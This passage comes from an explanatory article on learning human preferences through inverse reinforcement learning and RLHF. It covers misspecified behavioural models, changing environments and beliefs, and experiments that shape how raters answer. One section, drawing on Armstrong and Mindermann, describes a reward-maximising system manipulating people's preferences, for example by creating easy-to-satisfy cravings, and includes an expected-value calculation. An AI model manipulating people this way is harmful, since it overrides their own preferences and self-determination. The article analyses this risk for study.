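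| Exact calculation that assumes optimality | 72 | 98 | 9 |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one. When the rewards weren't known, a learner that started from an optimal planner and then adjusted it scored 85 or 86, depending on how it was trained. Without that starting point, it scored about zero, roughly as the impossibility result would suggest.

But the neural network planned less accurately than the exact calculation it replaced, which lowered performance by 11 points when the demonstrator was optimal. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, and they recommend combining data with what psychologists already know about people.

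The exact calculation also did surprisingly well with biased demonstrators, as long as they weren't noisy. It scored at least 96 for four of the five and 87.5 for the one that looked only a few steps ahead. The grids may be the main reason, since a robot could do well just by finding the best square and staying there, and most biased demonstrators eventually showed it where that was. Misjudging the noise lowered scores far more than these biases did.

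No people took part in these experiments. Shah and colleagues also call their first assumption very strong, because people use different rules of thumb for different tasks and may, for example, judge traffic well but mortgages badly. A psychologist could partly test the assumption by paying volunteers for points in two mazes and checking whether the same planner explains their moves in both. Even if it did, the volunteers might plan differently when choosing a career.

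A bias can help the learner infer a person's preferences if the learner's model accounts for it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards and a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her behaviour doesn't show which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. A learner that modelled the optimist as rational would have trouble explaining why she went near the hole.

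### How far a small mistake in the model can lead

No behavioural model will fit people exactly, so it matters whether a small mistake in the model leads to a small mistake in the rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, suggest that it often doesn't. Let f be the behavioural model that the learner assumes and g the way the person really chooses. Apart from some technical conditions, f is ε-robust to g if

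f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies distance(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε

Here R₂ is the person's true reward function and R₁ is one that the learner might infer from the same behaviour. The distance is 0 if the two rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they are exact opposites. An earlier paper by Skalse and Abate, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), also looked for exact conditions, but it treated two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so it couldn't distinguish small errors from large ones.

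Skalse and Abate calculate the distance after removing potential shaping and rescaling both reward functions to the same size, so the strength of a preference makes no difference. Suppose a softmax commuter slightly prefers the river road and means to take the motorway on 49 percent of mornings. On 4 percent of the mornings when she heads for the river road, she misses the turning and ends up on the motorway. The learner sees her on the motorway 51 percent of the time and infers that she prefers it. In this one choice, a rare slip has reversed the inferred preference, and the distance is at its maximum.

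Errors in the learner's assumed parameters, such as the discount factor, can be more serious. Suppose someone would pay at most £100 to get rid of a noise in her house for good. If her discount factor is 0.99 per day, a day without the noise is worth £100 × (1 − 0.99) = £1 to her. A learner that assumes 0.999, an error of less than 1%, will infer 10 pence, a tenth of the true value. A household robot that could silence the noise for 50 pence a day should do so, but with this estimate it would conclude that she would rather have the noise.

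Villin and colleagues sound much calmer about an imperfect demonstrator. For her, their bound on the loss from using the learned reward under dynamics P gains one extra term:

loss under P ≤ constant × (error from limited data + ε_mis)

The new term ε_mis is the most reward the demonstrator loses by acting imperfectly in any environment on the menu. More demonstrations cannot remove it. But if she does nearly as well as possible by her own standards, a system that uses the learned reward will too, given enough data. When the learner's only mistake is misjudging how noisy she is, the term grows with the square of the error, so it is a quarter as large for a 5 percent error as for a 10 percent one.

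Both results can be right, because the two papers measure different things. For the commuter who misses her turning, the two roads differ in value by only 0.04σ. Skalse and Abate count the reversal as a complete failure, which suits someone who wants to know what the commuter prefers. Someone who only has to choose her route can use the measure from Villin and colleagues, which would count a loss of at most 0.04σ per trip.

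Villin and colleagues also make a much stronger assumption, that a single reward function close to the true one explains everything the demonstrator does in all the environments. This covers a person who is slightly mistaken about the goal, but it excludes many familiar biases. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. She might still finish short assignments on time. A reward for missing deadlines would explain the late paper but not the assignments, so no single reward function close to her true one fits both.

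The proof also puts a tight limit on how far the two reward functions may differ. With ten-step demonstrations, σ = 1 and feature vectors no longer than 1, the weights must lie within about 0.009 of the true ones, apart from differences that no environment on the menu can reveal. With the 100-step demonstrations and low noise of the paper's own experiments, the limit is about 0.000005. The demonstrators in those experiments followed the assumed model exactly, so the experiments don't show what happens beyond the limit. People very probably exceed it, since Orsini and colleagues (2021), cited by Skalse and Abate, found detectable differences between human demonstrations and data generated from the standard models.

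### When people do not know how the new environment works

Another problem with any change to the dynamics is that the person may not know about it. In the earlier example, a jam leaves the commuter only an even chance of getting through at each step on the motorway. Suppose the river road is worth 0 to her, the motorway 1 and the office 10. If she knew about the jam, she would take the river road. But on the first morning she hasn't heard about it and takes the motorway as usual. A learner that assumes she knows the new dynamics will infer that the office is worth at most 2.2.

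The learner can avoid this error by using her beliefs instead of the real dynamics. With γ at 0.9 as before, if she expects to get through with probability q at each step, taking the motorway shows that

R(motorway) ≥ (0.1 + 0.9q) R(river road) + 0.9(1 − q) R(office)

Setting q at 0.5, as if she knew about the jam, gives the limit of 2.2. But on the first morning q is 1, so the office doesn't affect her choice, and the learner finds out only that she likes the motorway at least as much as the river road. The learner therefore gets no new information about a person's rewards from a change that the person doesn't know about. So a false traffic report would be as informative as a real jam if she believed it.

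Her beliefs then change as she gains experience. Suppose that her past experience amounts to 30 steps on which she got through, and that on each morning of the jam she gets stuck for one step and then gets through. She estimates q as the fraction of steps on which she got through, and each morning she chooses the better road according to her current estimate. If the learner already knows the values of the two roads, it can infer this much about the office:

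| Morning | Her estimate of q | Road taken | What the choice shows about the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | motorway | nothing |
| 2 | 0.969 | motorway | worth at most 35.6 |
| 3 | 0.941 | motorway | worth at most 18.9 |
| 4 | 0.917 | motorway | worth at most 13.3 |
| 5 | 0.895 | motorway | worth at most 10.6 |
| 6 | 0.875 | river road | worth at least 8.9 |

By the sixth morning, the learner has inferred that the office is worth between 8.9 and 10.6. If the commuter had known about the jam from the start, she would have taken the river road every morning, and the learner would have found out only that the office is worth at least 2.2. Each time the commuter revises her beliefs, the learner gets the equivalent of a new environment without having to build one.

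This depends on knowing what she believed at the start and how she revises those beliefs. If the learner assumed that her experience amounted to 60 steps instead of 30, it would put the office between 15.6 and 18.9, and her behaviour would not contradict that estimate. A learner that ignored her beliefs could explain her choices on all six mornings only by putting the office at exactly 2.2, where she would not care which road she took.

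Discarding the first week of data would solve the problem in this case, but people don't always find out the truth. Once the commuter has switched to the river road, she no longer sees the motorway. If the jam clears, she may go on avoiding the motorway for years, and a learner that assumes she knows the jam has cleared will conclude that she likes the river road better. An experimenter can prevent such errors by having her try both roads before using her choices as data.

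A learner may also try to infer beliefs from behaviour. Shah and colleagues mention a method by Reddy and colleagues (2018) for people who misunderstand the dynamics. But beliefs are part of the planner, so the earlier ambiguity returns. The commuter may stay on the motorway because she doesn't know about the jam or because she is in no hurry. However, the learner can compare people's stated beliefs with the facts, which it can't do with rewards. It could ask the commuter how long she expects each road to take and see how her answers change after a few trips.

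### When the environment changes the person

Suppose a city closes the motorway for six months, a commuter takes the river road instead, and she stays with it when the motorway reopens. Three different changes could explain this, and all three predict that she will take the river road tomorrow. Her preferences may have changed because she came to love the river. Her beliefs may have changed because she had never tried the river road and found that it had suited her better all along. Or her way of choosing may have changed because she got into a habit.

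Returning people to the first environment is a useful check. If the commuter behaves differently there than she did before, something about her has changed, and the learner should not use one reward function to explain both sets of observations. This check requires extra observations, and it cannot detect a preference that changes with the environment and changes back when the environment does.

The learner can also check whether any single reward function fits all the environments. In the example of the three rooms, the two policies supply only one more number than there are unknowns, so after most changes in the mouse's preferences, the learner would find a wrong reward function that fits both environments. With 18 states and five actions, two policies supply 144 numbers for 89 unknowns, so the learner would detect many more changes. But even if one reward function fits both policies, as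 Cao and colleagues' theorem requires, the person's preferences may still have changed.

The danger is greater when the learner itself can influence what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the product, and concludes that they really like it. To model this, they give every state two copies. In the first copy the person follows her usual policy, and in the second she follows a policy that the system has imposed on her. Three explanations fit her behaviour:

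- She is rational in both copies, and her preferences in the second really are the new ones.
- The system has overridden her choices in the second copy, and they happen to suit her new preferences.
- The system has overridden her choices, and her preferences are still the old ones.

Most people would choose the last explanation for someone who has been drugged or brainwashed, but behaviour alone doesn't favour it. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a system overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her policy scores poorly on that function. Applying this definition requires first deciding which reward function is hers.

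The system may manipulate a person's preferences even if it assigns a low probability to the new ones being genuine. Suppose that the most it can achieve by her old preferences is worth 1. It could instead make her crave something easy to supply and provide it constantly, which would be worth 30 by the new preferences and nothing by the old. If it assigns a 5 percent probability to the new preferences being the real ones, the expected value of manipulating her is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so it will manipulate her. A system that maximises expected reward can choose which new preferences to create, so it will look for the ones that are easiest to satisfy.

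If a person often acts against her own preferences, the system can satisfy them better by taking over her decisions. Under Armstrong and Mindermann's definition, even failing to make her perfectly rational would count as overriding her. They acknowledge that their model does not yet account for self-determination or mental integrity, which most people would object to losing.

### When people know that someone is learning from them

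People may also behave differently because they are being watched. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) reports that Treiman and colleagues found that people often change their answers when they believe a system will learn from them, and sometimes override their own judgement to teach it the norms they want it to have. This evidence comes from people training AI systems, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for drivers who know that an app records their routes.

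A commuter who wants her navigation app to send traffic away from the street outside a school might avoid that street whenever the app is on. The app's learner would infer that she dislikes the street, when she is trying to influence other people's routes. Her route choices reflect her values, but not in the way the learner's behavioural model assumes.

A driver may keep to the speed limit only when she knows that an app is recording her. If the app is on in every environment, changing the road layout will not reveal this. The learner will wrongly infer that she cares about speed limits, and its predictions will fail once the app is removed. To discover the error, it would have to compare how she drives when she knows she is being recorded with how she drives when she does not, which is hard to arrange with her informed consent.

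### Changing how people answer

Researchers can try to get people to choose the way a behavioural model assumes, rather than look for a model that fits how people already choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this for *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a method developers use to train language models on people's comparisons. Participants watched pairs of short paths in a delivery game and chose one from each pair. A vehicle lost 1 point for every move, gained 1 for every coin, and 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers taught everyone these rewards beforehand so that they could check the rewards learned from people's choices against the true ones.

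Most RLHF methods assume that people prefer the path that collects more reward. Another model assumes that they prefer the path with less *regret*, meaning the one that departs less from the best possible decisions. Suppose each move loses a point and each coin adds one. One path makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins, so it scores −1. Another makes three moves towards the destination and collects none, so it scores −3. The first path collects more reward, but the second ends six moves closer to the destination, so its total for the whole trip is 4 points higher if no other coins are on the way. A participant who thinks about the whole trip will choose the second path. A learner that assumes she compares only the points on each path may then conclude that she dislikes coins.

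The researchers tried several ways of making people's choices fit one model or the other more closely, and compared each group with a control group. The p-values refer to how well the model predicted people's choices.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Effect when the target was collected reward | Effect when the target was regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the relevant score for each path | 39 to 43 | closer (p < 0.01) | closer (p < 0.01) |
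| Taught people to calculate the score | 10 | closer (p < 0.01) | closer (p < 0.01) |
| Taught it in one game, then tested in another | 10 | closer (p < 0.01) | no clear difference |
| Reworded the question | 9 | closer (p < 0.05) | slightly closer, not significant |

In the last experiment, the control group saw the question "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups had to say which path had better immediate outcomes or which reflected better decision-making. When the researchers repeated the test in a game with random tunnels, neither new question had a significant effect in the intended direction, and one moved people significantly towards a model it was not meant to encourage.

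Most of these experiments had small groups. The tests compared individual answers, and ten people could give up to 500 of them, but answers from the same person are probably not independent. The first experiment provides stronger evidence because each group had about 40 people. However, its method is the least practical, because nobody can display the true score while the reward function is still unknown.

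Learners usually recovered better rewards from people who had been influenced to answer more as the model predicts. But when people learned to calculate collected reward, their answers fitted the model based on it better, while the rewards learned from those answers led to worse behaviour than the rewards learned from the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the model. Even if people follow a behavioural model closely, their answers may not determine the reward function.

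In the experiment with two games, untrained people in the control groups already followed the regret model more closely than trained people followed the model of collected reward. At least in this experiment, people's natural answers were therefore further from the collected-reward model, which most RLHF methods assume, than from the regret model. The two preference models largely agree when a language model gives a single answer to a prompt, but they would differ again if people compared long conversations.

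Changing the environment can separate two reward functions if the person keeps choosing in the same way. Changing the question or training the person leaves the environment alone and is meant to bring her way of choosing closer to what the learner assumes. The two approaches can also complement each other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting answers under more than one model. In their example of a lottery, comparing collected rewards shows that winning is better than losing, while comparing regret shows that buying a ticket is a mistake.

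These experiments can't show that the method leaves people's own preferences intact, because the participants were applying rewards that the researchers had taught them. Outside a game, someone asked which route reflects better decision-making may answer as a driving instructor would. The learner would then get consistent answers that fit its model well but describe a good driver's preferences instead of that person's own.
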